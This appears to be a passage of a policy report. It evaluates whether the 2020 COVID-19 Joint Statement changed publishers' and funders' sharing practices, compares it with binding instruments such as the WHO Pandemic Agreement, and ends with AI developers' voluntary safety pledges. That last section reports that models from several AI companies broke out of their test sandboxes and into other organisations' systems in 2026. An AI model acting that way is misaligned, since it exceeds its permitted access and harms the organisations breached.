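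Political scientists have had the same argument about treaties. Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, even with little enforcement, and some researchers concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that compliance is often high because governments write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether a treaty changes how its members behave or merely identifies the governments that were already going to behave that way. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that it can do both, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out a real effect.

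Most signatories that answered the survey by Chiarelli and colleagues said the Joint Statement fitted what they were already doing, so it certainly attracted like-minded organisations. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues tried to find out whether it also changed what any signatories did. Their statistical annex contains the only comparison of signatories with non-signatories made for this purpose.

### Four groups of papers

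Vignola-Gagné's team used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in one group with the change in a comparison group. They sorted papers into four groups:

- A: COVID-19 papers from 2020 and 2021 with a link to a signatory
- B: papers from 2018 and 2019 on other respiratory viruses, such as influenza and SARS, with a link to an organisation that later signed
- C: COVID-19 papers from 2020 and 2021 with no signatory involved
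- D: papers from 2018 and 2019 on other respiratory viruses with no later signatory involved

The estimated effect of the Joint Statement is (A − B) − (C − D), where each letter is the percentage of papers in that group that had, for example, a preprint. A − B alone would also include changes the pandemic caused regardless of the pledge, and A − C alone would include any lead the signatories already had.

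For preprints, the simplest version of the calculation looks like this:

| | 2018–2019, other respiratory viruses | 2020–2021, COVID-19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a signatory | 2% | 11% | +9 points |
| No signatory involved | 1% | 5% | +4 points |

The difference is (11 − 2) − (5 − 1), or 5 percentage points (4.6 before rounding). This means that about five of every 100 COVID-19 papers linked to a signatory had a preprint only because of the Joint Statement.

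That reading assumes that, without the pledge, the preprint share would have risen by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Nobody can check this directly, and it matters a great deal when the starting figures are this small. Preprints became about five times as common among papers with no signatory involved. If the pandemic had also multiplied the signatories' share by five, it would have risen from 2% to 10% without any pledge, and the Joint Statement would account for one point of the increase instead of five. Neither assumption is more obviously right than the other, and the calculation is rough because the percentages are rounded.

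### Six versions of the comparison

A paper could be linked to a signatory through its journal, its funder or its authors' employer. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues left employers out of the main comparison, partly because these accounted for only about 3,000 papers. Their broad definition of a signatory paper required a signatory journal or funder, and their narrow one required both.

They combined each definition with three ways of choosing the papers, which makes six versions:

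- all the papers they could classify
- only papers with at least one author who had published in all four groups
- papers by such authors, weighted so that the same people made up the same share of every group

The restriction on authors addresses the possibility that signatory papers came from different kinds of people. Suppose a virologist published on influenza before the pandemic and on COVID-19 during it, each time in both signatory and non-signatory journals. Her seniority and field are much the same in all four groups of papers, so neither can explain a difference between the groups. However, few researchers have published so widely, and those who have are probably not typical.

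The team also calculated a stability interval for each estimate. They drew papers at random from each group, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they had a new set of the same size, and then recalculated the estimate. They repeated this many times, and the interval covers 95% of the results. If it excludes zero, the sign of the estimate probably doesn't depend on which papers happened to be in the sample.

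A stability interval does not show whether the comparison is fair. If signatories would have posted more preprints even without the statement, resampling the same papers will repeat the error. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues treated agreement between the six versions as a sign of robustness. This is reasonable up to a point, but all six use overlapping papers and the same list of signatories, so a flaw in the basic comparison would probably affect them all.

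### The estimates

| Outcome | Lowest and highest estimate, in percentage points | Versions showing a gain for signatories | Versions whose interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint before the journal paper | +4.6 to +28.7 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Free to read on the publisher's site, no open licence | +7.2 to +18.2 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Free access of any kind | −11.8 to +9.5 | 4 of 6 | 2 (one gain, one loss) |
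| Gold open access | −14.8 to −0.4 | 0 of 6 | 1 (a loss) |
| Data availability statement | −21.4 to +6.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Repository named in that statement | −2.2 to +12.2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

Source: Vignola-Gagné and colleagues; the last two columns are counted from their estimates and intervals

Preprints are the only outcome with a clear gain in every version of the analysis. The highest estimate, 28.7 points, comes from the narrow definition and the restricted set of authors. There, the signatories' share rose from 5% to 45% and the others' from 0% to 12%. This estimate applies to a small number of busy researchers with signatory funders and journals. For signatory papers in general, the better estimate is 4.6 points, with a narrow interval of 3.6 to 5.8.

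Signatories also gained in all six versions of the analysis in the share of papers that were free to read without an open licence. Vignola-Gagné's team describe this gain as robust in four versions, but only three of their published intervals exclude zero. The pattern is still easy to believe, because the share roughly doubled among signatory papers and hardly changed among the others.

Estimates of the Joint Statement's effect on free access as a whole are mixed, with some positive and some negative. One reason is that signatories had little room to improve. In one version, the share of their papers that were free rose from 94% to 99%, while the share for non-signatories rose from 84% to 100%. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimate of about −11 percentage points for signatories. This negative estimate is not evidence that the statement did harm, but there is also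 no good evidence that it increased free access as a whole, which was the promise signatories kept best.

The estimate for gold open access is negative in every version, because signatories' share stayed level while non-signatories' share rose. But five of the six intervals include zero, so the evidence is too weak for Chiarelli and colleagues' conclusion that the Joint Statement probably led to a relative loss of gold open access.

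The figures on data sharing do not show whether the statement changed what signatories did. One interval for data availability statements runs from −109 to +52 points, which is compatible with almost any effect. The team could not calculate some versions of the estimate because there were too few papers.

Vignola-Gagné and colleagues also measured how often policy documents cited the papers, using an index on which 1 is the average for a paper of the same field and year. In the simplest version of the comparison, the index rose from 3.6 to 13.0 for signatories' papers and from 3.5 to 6.6 for the others. All six versions show a gain, but only two of the intervals exclude zero. The researchers think the Joint Statement probably contributed, but they did not test whether the papers with preprints or shared data were the ones policymakers cited.

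Another explanation is that the most important COVID-19 studies went to leading journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, both signatories. Policymakers would have cited these studies whatever the journals had promised. If researchers with urgent results were also more likely to post preprints, the concentration of their studies in signatory journals would have inflated the estimate for preprints.

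### Reasons the effect may be smaller

Under this method, anything new that signatories did in the pandemic and non-signatories did not is counted as an effect of the Joint Statement. Chiarelli and colleagues asked signatories whether they had begun their response before the Joint Statement, at about the same time as they signed, or as a result of signing. A wide range of organisations had started before they signed. One publisher wrote, "We already complied with the call from Wellcome."

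Springer Nature told Waltman and colleagues that it had acted "unilaterally" before it signed the statement, though it had already signed the Zika Statement, which may have influenced it. Elsevier's actions are harder to attribute to a pledge, because it had not signed the Zika Statement as a company and its COVID-19 page was online before its name appeared on the new statement's list of signatories. It would probably have opened many of its papers without either pledge. Elsevier was also one of the five publishers responsible for most of the papers that were free to read but had no open licence, so the estimated effect of the statement on that outcome looks too high.

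Signatories were also subject to other influences. The science advisers' letter of March 2020 made a similar request to many of the same publishers. The US National Institutes of Health, a signatory funder, had encouraged preprints since 2017. In June 2020 it began a pilot that eventually added more than 3,200 preprints by its grant-holders to PubMed Central. Chiarelli and colleagues could not separate the effects of such initiatives from those of the Joint Statement.

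According to Waltman and colleagues, publishers set up the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative partly to work out how to carry out the Joint Statement. If the initiative persuaded authors to post preprints, the statement was partly responsible.

The organisations that did not sign the Joint Statement are an unreliable guide to what signatories would have done if they had not signed. Waltman's team suggest that some had not heard of the statement, lacked the capacity to take part or disagreed with its approach. A small journal without the staff to join probably also lacked the staff to email every COVID-19 author about preprints. Comparing such a journal with PLOS or eLife partly measures their difference in resources, which mattered more once the pandemic began.

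### Reasons the effect may be larger

Other problems could instead make the formula understate the Joint Statement's effect. The statement was a public appeal to all researchers, and it may have influenced people who had no connection with a signatory. The formula subtracts any such influence because it treats the change among non-signatory papers as something that would have happened anyway.

This is a particular problem for preprints, because an author posts one before knowing which journal will accept the paper. Suppose she posts a preprint because *The Lancet* has promised not to hold it against her, but *The Lancet* rejects the paper and a journal that never signed publishes it. Her preprint then counts toward the comparison group, even though the pledge led her to post it.

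The search terms that Vignola-Gagné and colleagues used to find acknowledgements of signatory funders caught only 70% of them, so the comparison group must include some papers that signatories funded. This makes the two groups look more alike. The search for preprints also left out Research Square, the server that Springer Nature offered its authors, so it probably missed more preprints from signatory journals than from others.

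Any lasting effect of the journals' 2016 promise on preprints was already present in the papers from 2018 and 2019, so the formula removes it. At best, the estimates measure what the Joint Statement added to the earlier pledges, and they could be close to zero even if those pledges had a large effect.

Two further weaknesses could bias the result either way. The first is that the team could classify only 37% of COVID-19 journal papers and 13% of preprints, which left too few preprints to apply the method to data sharing in them. Among the unclassified journal papers, 34% were free to read without an open licence, almost the same share as in signatory journals. This suggests that many of them came from signatory journals, but only 4.5% had a preprint. If so, signatories' papers had preprints less often than the classified papers indicate, and the gain was probably smaller too. When the unclassified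 papers are included, about 7% of all COVID-19 papers had a preprint.

The estimate may also be off because COVID-19 research covered far more subjects than earlier work on respiratory viruses, which was mostly biomedical. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all wrote about the pandemic, and their fields have different publishing habits. The estimate is too high if these newcomers published more often in non-signatory journals and rarely posted preprints, and too low if they were used to posting preprints. The estimates for preprints remained positive when the comparison included only authors who had published in all four groups, which excludes most newcomers.

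### Who paid for the evaluation, and who did it

Elsevier, the owner of Science-Metrix, signed the Joint Statement, and so did three of its other businesses: Cell Press, *The Lancet* and the preprint server SSRN. Wellcome commissioned the evaluation together with two other signatories, UK Research and Innovation and the Gates Foundation. Staff from all three sat on the study's advisory group. At least seven of the 16 people Chiarelli and colleagues interviewed worked for signatories.

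All of these people had some reason to want a favourable verdict. But the evaluators reported that signatories had broadly failed on preprints and data. They also reported that free reading had grown while gold open access had not, an awkward result for Elsevier. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues also urge caution and admit that their method was probably not designed for so much change in so short a time. The code they released doesn't cover the resampling, so other researchers can recalculate the percentages but would have to write their own program to check the intervals.

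Any influence the interests had is more likely to have been on the wording than on the numbers. The main report concludes that the Joint Statement "did have an impact". Science-Metrix's own summary, *Assessing the evolution of open science practices* (2022), calls the question complicated and does not reach that conclusion. Wellcome's *Investigating the effects of open sharing commitments* acknowledges that it was hard to tell whether signatories had changed because of the Joint Statement or because of other shifts in research. Wellcome's version is the fairest of the three, given the weaknesses of the comparison.

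### What the Zika Statement achieved

The evaluators also looked at the 2016 Zika Statement to see whether the effect of such a pledge lasts. Between 2016 and 2020, 7% of Zika papers linked to a signatory of the statement had a preprint, compared with 2% of other Zika papers. The shares that named a data repository were 7% and 3%.

These gaps do not measure the pledge's effect, because the signatories may already have been sharing more than others before it. Scientists had published too little on Zika before 2016 to give Vignola-Gagné and colleagues a baseline, so the team compared Zika research with research on dengue, yellow fever and other viral diseases spread by insects and ticks.

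From 2016 to 2018, about 5% of signatories' Zika papers had a preprint each year, more than in any of the other groups. The team think the Zika Statement probably increased preprint and data sharing in 2016 and 2017, but they found no separate effect after 2018. By 2020, the share of the same organisations' papers with a preprint was about the same for Zika (10%) as for the other diseases (9%).

They found no clear effect on access to papers, even at the start. Between 80% and 90% of signatories' papers were free throughout the period, whether or not they were about Zika. Publishers made some Zika papers free to read without an open licence, but they did this for non-signatories too. The share of Zika papers made free this way reached 24% for signatories in 2016 and 23% for non-signatories in 2017, and later fell to about 10% for both.

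The measurable effect of the Zika Statement lasted about two years, and COVID-19 arrived four years after the statement. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that pledges made in one crisis will still affect behaviour in the next. A more favourable interpretation is that signatories learned to share data during the Zika epidemic and then did the same for other diseases. The evaluators acknowledge this possibility but could not test it.

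The Zika figures also weaken the case that the Joint Statement had an effect. Between 2018 and 2019, before COVID-19, the share of papers with a preprint rose from 2% to 6% in the Zika signatories' research on dengue and the other comparison diseases. The share rose only slightly for non-signatories' Zika papers over the same period. Most of the Zika signatories went on to sign the Joint Statement. So the organisations that signed in 2020 seem to have already been moving towards preprints faster than others, and a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute the continuation of that trend to the new pledge.

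Because of this earlier trend, the 4.6-point estimate is more likely too high than too low, although the Joint Statement's influence on non-signatories could offset some of the error. The statement probably persuaded some authors to post preprints they would otherwise have kept back. An effect of one or two points would fit the evidence about as well as one of five.

### Changes that signatories attributed to the pledge

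Individual signatories' accounts of what they changed are in some ways better evidence than the averages, because they can link a specific rule change to the pledge. Hindawi had let authors offer their data on request. For COVID-19 papers, it decided to require authors to deposit their data in a public repository, and it told Waltman and colleagues that it had done so in response to the Joint Statement and its membership of the Rapid Review Initiative.

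Some funders changed their terms too. The Health Research Board in Ireland required applicants for its 2020 COVID-19 grants to submit a data management plan, and grant-holders to share their data rapidly. UK Research and Innovation added open access conditions to its COVID-19 grants. Chiarelli and colleagues present both as ways of carrying out the Joint Statement, though either funder might have written similar terms without it. Another funder told them that the greater acceptance of early sharing had helped it to "bring other national funders along", which describes a general change in attitudes during the pandemic as much as the effect of any one document.

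These few cases come from organisations that were willing to talk about their efforts. They suggest that the Joint Statement had most influence where someone inside an organisation turned its loose wording into a rule for authors or grant-holders. Even then, change could be slow. In December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, Hindawi was still changing its journals' procedures to apply its new data rule.

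## Monitoring, enforcement and binding alternatives

Hindawi tightened its data rule because its own staff chose to. The Joint Statement had no targets, reporting requirements or penalties, so a signatory that did nothing was unlikely to be noticed. Nobody had decided in advance how to judge whether the pledge had worked, so Chiarelli and colleagues had to devise their own measures two years later. They did not set out to assess individual signatories, so their evaluation does not show which of the 160 kept their promises.

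### Who checked

Chiarelli and colleagues asked signatories whether they had monitored how well they met the commitments. Twelve funders and 15 publishers, journals and learned societies answered. Most of the funders had not monitored anything. Publishers were more likely to have done so, and some were still doing it in 2022. They tracked COVID-19 papers through their submission systems, or counted how many of their articles had a preprint or a linked dataset. Publishers with many journals found it harder to check what authors did.

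One funder said it did "not have the instruments" to monitor its success, and that data sharing was even harder to track than the rest. Funders have less direct access to the evidence than publishers do, and usually learn what happened to data from grant-holders' reports or surveys, such as one UK Research and Innovation ran during the pandemic. A proper check also takes time, because someone has to read each paper's data availability statement and follow the link, as Borghi's team did.

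Another reason some funders gave was that if publishers complied, their funded authors would be complying too. This holds for free access to papers in signatory journals, but not for preprints and data, where publishers themselves relied on authors, or for papers that funded researchers published in journals that had not signed.

The evaluation found no funder or publisher with measures against people who broke the commitments. Wellcome's 2021 preprint rule carried penalties, but it was part of the funder's general open access policy.

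Funders had made a similar pledge in January 2011, when a group of them published a joint statement asking for health research data to be shared in an equitable, ethical and efficient way. Nearly eight years later, Terry and colleagues described compliance with funders' data policies as very low outside fields such as genomics. Of 58 clinical trials on the pathogens that most worried WHO, only two had a link to their data in the trial registry. They thought funders might be partly to blame for offering researchers little guidance or money, and they called for better monitoring. Terry's co-author Littler worked at Wellcome, which published the COVID-19 Joint Statement thirteen months later without any monitoring.

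### Who could act alone

A publisher can keep a promise of free access by changing a setting on its website, but a funder that promises shared data depends on researchers who never signed the pledge. The funder has to write the requirement into a grant, and the researcher then has to prepare and deposit the data, perhaps years later. The funder has most influence before it awards the money and when the researcher next applies, and it can do little in between except send reminders.

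Chiarelli and colleagues expected a funder's signature to affect only its new calls for COVID-19 research. But much of the early work in 2020 came from scientists who had redirected existing projects to the virus, and their grants may have had older terms.

Journals could require data sharing at a better time than funders could. When an author submits a paper, the editor can refuse to publish it until the data are in a repository. The author can then submit it elsewhere, so journals have good reason to adopt such a rule together.

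Employers could also have done more, since they decide on promotions. The few that signed made modest but useful changes. One research organisation altered its press policy so it could publicise preprints as well as journal papers, and another required all new COVID-19 projects to share data as early as possible. Others provided staff to help researchers prepare their data, which matters because researchers who are willing to share may not have the time.

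### Six recommendations and a caveat

Chiarelli and colleagues made six recommendations for future statements:

1. Expect more on data and preprints. Funders and journals could make a preprint a condition of funding or acceptance, and ask for the identifier that a repository gives to each dataset.
2. Publish a plan for monitoring with the statement or within weeks of it, including the figures that each type of signatory should collect.
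3. Spell out what each type of organisation should do, with guidance on how to do it.
4. Give signatories a way to learn from one another, so that a small publisher need not invent a procedure that a large one already has.
5. Consider the long-term effects of each commitment, such as the growth of free reading that publishers can withdraw.
6. Assess the effects on poorer countries, and make sure that researchers there get credit when others reuse their work.

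None of the six recommendations is a penalty. Under the second, signatories would audit themselves, so a future statement that followed all six would still rely on embarrassment for enforcement. That can work, but only if somebody publishes the results by name.

Chiarelli and colleagues also concede that specific targets may deter some organisations from signing. They expect closer compliance by the remaining signatories to more than make up for this loss, but they offer no evidence, and their own figures suggest that the outcome depends on what signatories promise.

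Among COVID-19 papers, 12% of those in signatory journals had a preprint, against 5% of those with no signatory involved. If stricter terms had driven away journals with half of the signatories' papers, and the preprint rate at those journals had fallen to 5%, the remaining journals would have needed a rate of 19% to produce as many preprints as before. That looks achievable, given that eLife had reached nearly 70% before it made preprints compulsory. For free access, the figures were 92% and 82%, and the same calculation gives an impossible 102%. The calculation is generous to the Joint Statement, because journals that left would probably not have fallen to the level of non-signatories. Even so, it suggests that strict terms are worth losing signatories for when compliance is poor, but not when it is already high.

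Wellcome could have had both wide participation and stronger commitments by asking everyone to sign a loose promise on access and inviting willing signatories to also sign a stricter one on preprints and data.

### Instruments that bind more firmly

Funders and governments had used stronger instruments than a joint statement well before 2020, and have negotiated another since.

| Instrument | Who is bound, and how | What triggers the duty | How it has fared |
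|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Statement, 2020 | Signatories, by a public promise | The COVID-19 outbreak | Most papers free to read, few preprints or data deposits |
| Wellcome's clinical trials policy, 2018 | Grant-holders, by the terms of the grant | Any trial that Wellcome funds | Nearly all trials registered, many results late |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | Genome laboratories, by their funders' terms | Assembling a stretch of DNA sequence | Daily release became normal |
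| Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, 2011 | Drug companies, by contract with WHO | Receiving a virus sample; for vaccine supplies, a pandemic | Companies have signed, but no influenza pandemic has tested it |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Governments, by treaty; companies, by contract | Under negotiation | Not in force |

Wellcome makes its clinical trials policy a condition of its grants and checks whether researchers comply. Since May 2018, grant holders have had to register their trials along with a data-sharing plan, publish the protocol and analysis plan before they finish recruiting, and post summary results within 12 months of finishing the trial. Wellcome promised to publish compliance figures every year. Researchers who don't comply get a warning and time to correct the problem. If they still don't comply, they cannot apply for more funding.

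By September 2023, Wellcome had found 126 funded trials that had started recruiting, and 124 of them (98%) were in an approved registry. Of the 122 that were still active or complete, 109 included a data-sharing plan. 24 of these plans ruled out sharing individual patient data, and in 8 the researchers were undecided. The other 77, or 63% of the 122, planned to share it, compared with the 14% that Merson's team had found among COVID-19 trials in general. Wellcome's grant-holders are not typical of researchers, and those who plan to share data may not do so, but a gap this wide suggests that the condition had some effect.

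They did much worse at reporting results than at registering trials. Of the 56 completed trials, 32 had passed the 12-month deadline for posting a summary in the registry, and 20 of those had no summary there. Both the protocol and the analysis plan had been published for only 27 of the 72 trials that had finished recruiting. The difference probably has to do with when researchers face consequences. Leading journals refuse to publish unregistered trials, so a researcher who doesn't register may not get the paper published. Posting a summary late has no consequence until the researcher next applies to Wellcome, and a researcher near retirement may never apply again.

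### Human DNA within 24 hours

The Bermuda Principles are the best-known success of this approach. The leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, agreed on them at a Wellcome-sponsored meeting in Bermuda in February 1996. Laboratories should release assembled sequences longer than about 1,000 bases, the chemical letters of DNA, preferably within 24 hours, and submit finished sequences to public databases immediately. They would not get a period of private use to write papers or file patents first.

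The agreement was no more enforceable in itself than the Joint Statement. It became binding because the US National Institutes of Health and Wellcome, which together funded about 90% of the human sequencing, wrote daily release into their funding policies over the next two years. To stay in the project, Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to existing or planned policies that conflicted with the agreement.

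Daily release of sequence data was easier to achieve than data sharing on COVID-19. A small number of laboratories did most of the sequencing, and their grants were solely for that purpose. The data came in a standard format, and funders could check the public databases to see whether a laboratory was depositing. Daily release also helped the laboratories coordinate their work and spot errors. The trigger for release was unusually clear, because researchers know when a piece of sequence has reached 1,000 bases, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether an outbreak is an emergency.

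Grant conditions bind only grant recipients, so Celera Genomics, founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome privately, could download the public project's data every day while restricting access to its own. The public laboratories also worried that others would analyse their data before they could. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and scientists reaffirmed rapid release but asked users to respect the producers' wish to publish the first full analysis. Wellcome had learned by 2003 that early release needs some protection for those who release data, but the Joint Statement offered them very little.

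### Influenza samples in exchange for vaccine

For a long time, countries sent influenza virus samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. Nobody paid for the samples or promised anything in return. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending its samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had by then killed more people there than in any other country. The Indonesian government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain from the country, and objected that Indonesians would be unable to afford, or even obtain, a vaccine that their own samples had made possible.

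Critics replied, also with some justification, that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories could not track how the virus was changing. The refusal also got results that years of polite complaint had not. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation.

The framework works through legally binding contracts, although it is not itself a treaty. A manufacturer that wants samples of a potentially pandemic influenza virus from the network must first sign an agreement with WHO. A vaccine company chooses its obligations from a list that includes donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it makes, reserving at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. Companies that use the network also contribute a total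 of about $28 million a year, set at half of the network's running costs.

This is a full advance commitment. The company signs before a pandemic, when it wants the sample and does not know who will need the vaccine most. It promises a stated quantity to a named organisation, which could take it to arbitration. The authors and publishers who benefited from the Joint Statement's loose wording faced no comparable risk of enforcement.

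The framework has two known weaknesses. It covers only influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to COVID-19. Its contracts also depend on a company receiving a physical sample. Designing a vaccine from a genetic sequence alone, as manufacturers did in 2020, has become much easier since 2011. A company that works this way may never need to sign a contract.

The vaccine also might not arrive. The last influenza pandemic was in 2009, so WHO has never had to call in the doses. Even a company that signed in good faith may be unable to deliver if its government needs the doses at home. In spring 2021, when COVID-19 infections were soaring in India, the Indian government held back exports by the Serum Institute of India, which had contracted to supply COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

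### What companies gave when asked

During the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners and WHO also asked companies to share commercially valuable things without a contract. A group of scientists and lawyers launched the Open COVID Pledge in spring 2020. Chiarelli and colleagues describe it as an initiative for private companies to make their intellectual property free to use during the pandemic. Companies that joined granted a public licence that let anyone use their patents against COVID-19 without asking.

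Early members of the pledge included Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which together held an enormous number of patents. None of the leading COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers joined, probably because they had more to lose. A drug company may depend on a handful of patents for most of its income, whereas Intel sells computer chips and would have lost little if an engineer had used one of its patents in a ventilator. The pledge's benefits are hard to measure because people who used the patents did not have to report it.

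In October 2020, Moderna promised that while the pandemic continued, it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against others making vaccines to combat it. In March 2022, while WHO's emergency declaration was still in force, Moderna limited the promise to vaccines intended for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It sued Pfizer and BioNTech for infringement that August, but did not seek damages for sales before the March change. The promise had value while it lasted, but because Moderna had written it, the company could decide when circumstances had changed.

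A patent also leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know. When WHO set up a centre in South Africa to teach vaccine production to poorer countries, Moderna did not help, and scientists there had to use public information to work out how to copy its vaccine.

WHO's COVID-19 Technology Access Pool was meant to cover this know-how as well as patents and data. WHO and Costa Rica launched it in May 2020 with the Solidarity Call to Action, a public appeal for voluntary, non-exclusive and transparent licences. About 30 countries supported it at the start, mostly low- or middle-income countries and a few in Europe, such as Norway and the Netherlands. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had much more to contribute, did not join.

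The large drug companies did too. The head of Pfizer called the idea "nonsense" and dangerous, and others in the industry argued that without intellectual property companies would have no reason to invest in the next vaccine. The companies had a case, since they were spending heavily on products that might fail. But governments were carrying a good part of that risk through research grants and orders for vaccines that did not yet exist. Governments could have required companies to join the pool in return for this money, but they mostly did not.

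The pool received its first licence, for an antibody test from Spain's national research council, in November 2021, a year and a half after its launch. The US National Institutes of Health added 11 technologies in 2022. In August 2023, three months after WHO declared the emergency over, Medigen, a small company in Taiwan, became the first vaccine manufacturer to join.

Companies were more willing to share when they could set the terms. In late 2021 Merck and Pfizer licensed their COVID-19 pills to the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that arranges production of cheap generic drugs. Pfizer's licence covered 95 countries and Merck's 105, and the companies would have earned relatively little in nearly all of them. The licences probably helped more patients than the Technology Access Pool did, but they left out many middle-income countries that also struggled to pay.

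### A treaty without its annex

Governments concluded that they needed a binding agreement in place before the next pandemic. On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. They could not agree on its central bargain, which they left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under this bargain, as described in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get rapid and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

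The WHO pandemic agreement adopted in 2025 would extend the influenza framework's exchange to other diseases and include sequences. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the relevant products they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

The annex was due in May 2026, but the member states extended the talks by a year. By then governments broadly agreed that there should be contracts, and were arguing about how much of them to fix in advance. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that the extension gave negotiators an express mandate to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". More than 80 countries, many of them African, had already submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The annex could include complete contracts, or it could set minimum requirements and let WHO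 negotiate with each manufacturer later. The second option would be quicker to agree, but it would postpone the hardest bargaining, possibly until an outbreak had begun and manufacturers had many richer customers.

The African countries and the European Union had each proposed a model by July 2026. Buder notes that both include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and a role for existing sequence databases. The models differ on where samples and data should be kept, under what conditions others could use them, and when a company's obligations would begin.

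Under the African model, samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that a manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement with that country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before it could see either. This would close the gap in the influenza framework that lets companies work from sequences without signing. The risk is a delay that laboratories did not face with the first coronavirus genome, which they could take from GenBank without signing anything.

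Pakistan, speaking for its region, responded to the point that companies can find sequences anyway by telling the meeting in November 2026 that availability somewhere "is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". It argued that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return, and Indonesia's behaviour in 2007 supports this. Indonesia told the same meeting that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

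The dispute has been bitter at times. In September the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). When talks resumed on 14 September, almost every regional group that spoke raised contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). After the pledges of 2020, it is understandable that poorer countries would want companies to sign contracts.

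Negotiators have not settled the trigger either. The draft they discussed in September would cover any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. It would apply as soon as a laboratory detected the pathogen, long before any WHO declaration, as GloPID-R had wanted funders' rules to do. But Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the wording was still open to consultation, including whether to add a list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza. If influenza is excluded, it will presumably remain under the 2011 framework.

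A finished treaty would still have limits. WHO cannot fine a government or order it to release a sample. The International Health Regulations are already binding but also carry no penalties, and China was bound by them in early 2020 when its officials restricted what scientists there could share. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part. Contracts could still bind American companies that want access to the samples and data, which is another reason the argument over contracts matters.

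The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March, and the member states hope to adopt the annex in May 2027. Governments can sign the Pandemic Agreement only after the annex is adopted, and it will take effect once 60 have ratified it.

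## What AI developers have promised to share, and what they have shared

AI developers made pledges similar to the Joint Statement in 2023 and 2024, and laws in the European Union and California now require them to report some incidents to officials. These commitments were first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, when it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. All four companies acknowledged the incidents, some much sooner than others, but there is little sign that they did so because of any pledge or law.

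### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including those four, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. One commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Like "work together to help ensure" in the Joint Statement, this wording made it hard to say that any one company had failed. A company had to set up or join a forum for exchanging such information, but it did not have to share anything specific there, and the text had no trigger, deadline or penalty.

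The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California now has such a law but there is no federal equivalent, so a company could argue either that its promise still stands or that it has expired.

Sixteen companies signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish a framework explaining how they would handle severe risks, and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. They also promised to be open about how they carried this out, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and each company could decide what was too sensitive to publish.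 This promise of openness covered plans for managing risk, so it did not clearly require companies to report accidents.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

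In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance with the earlier pledge. They used a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments to assess what each of the 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

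A company with good security that it never described would also have scored zero, so these figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. This matters even more for information sharing, because outsiders can confirm that a company has joined a forum, which is most of what companies committed to do, but not whether it has ever used the forum to warn a competitor.

### A private agreement among competitors

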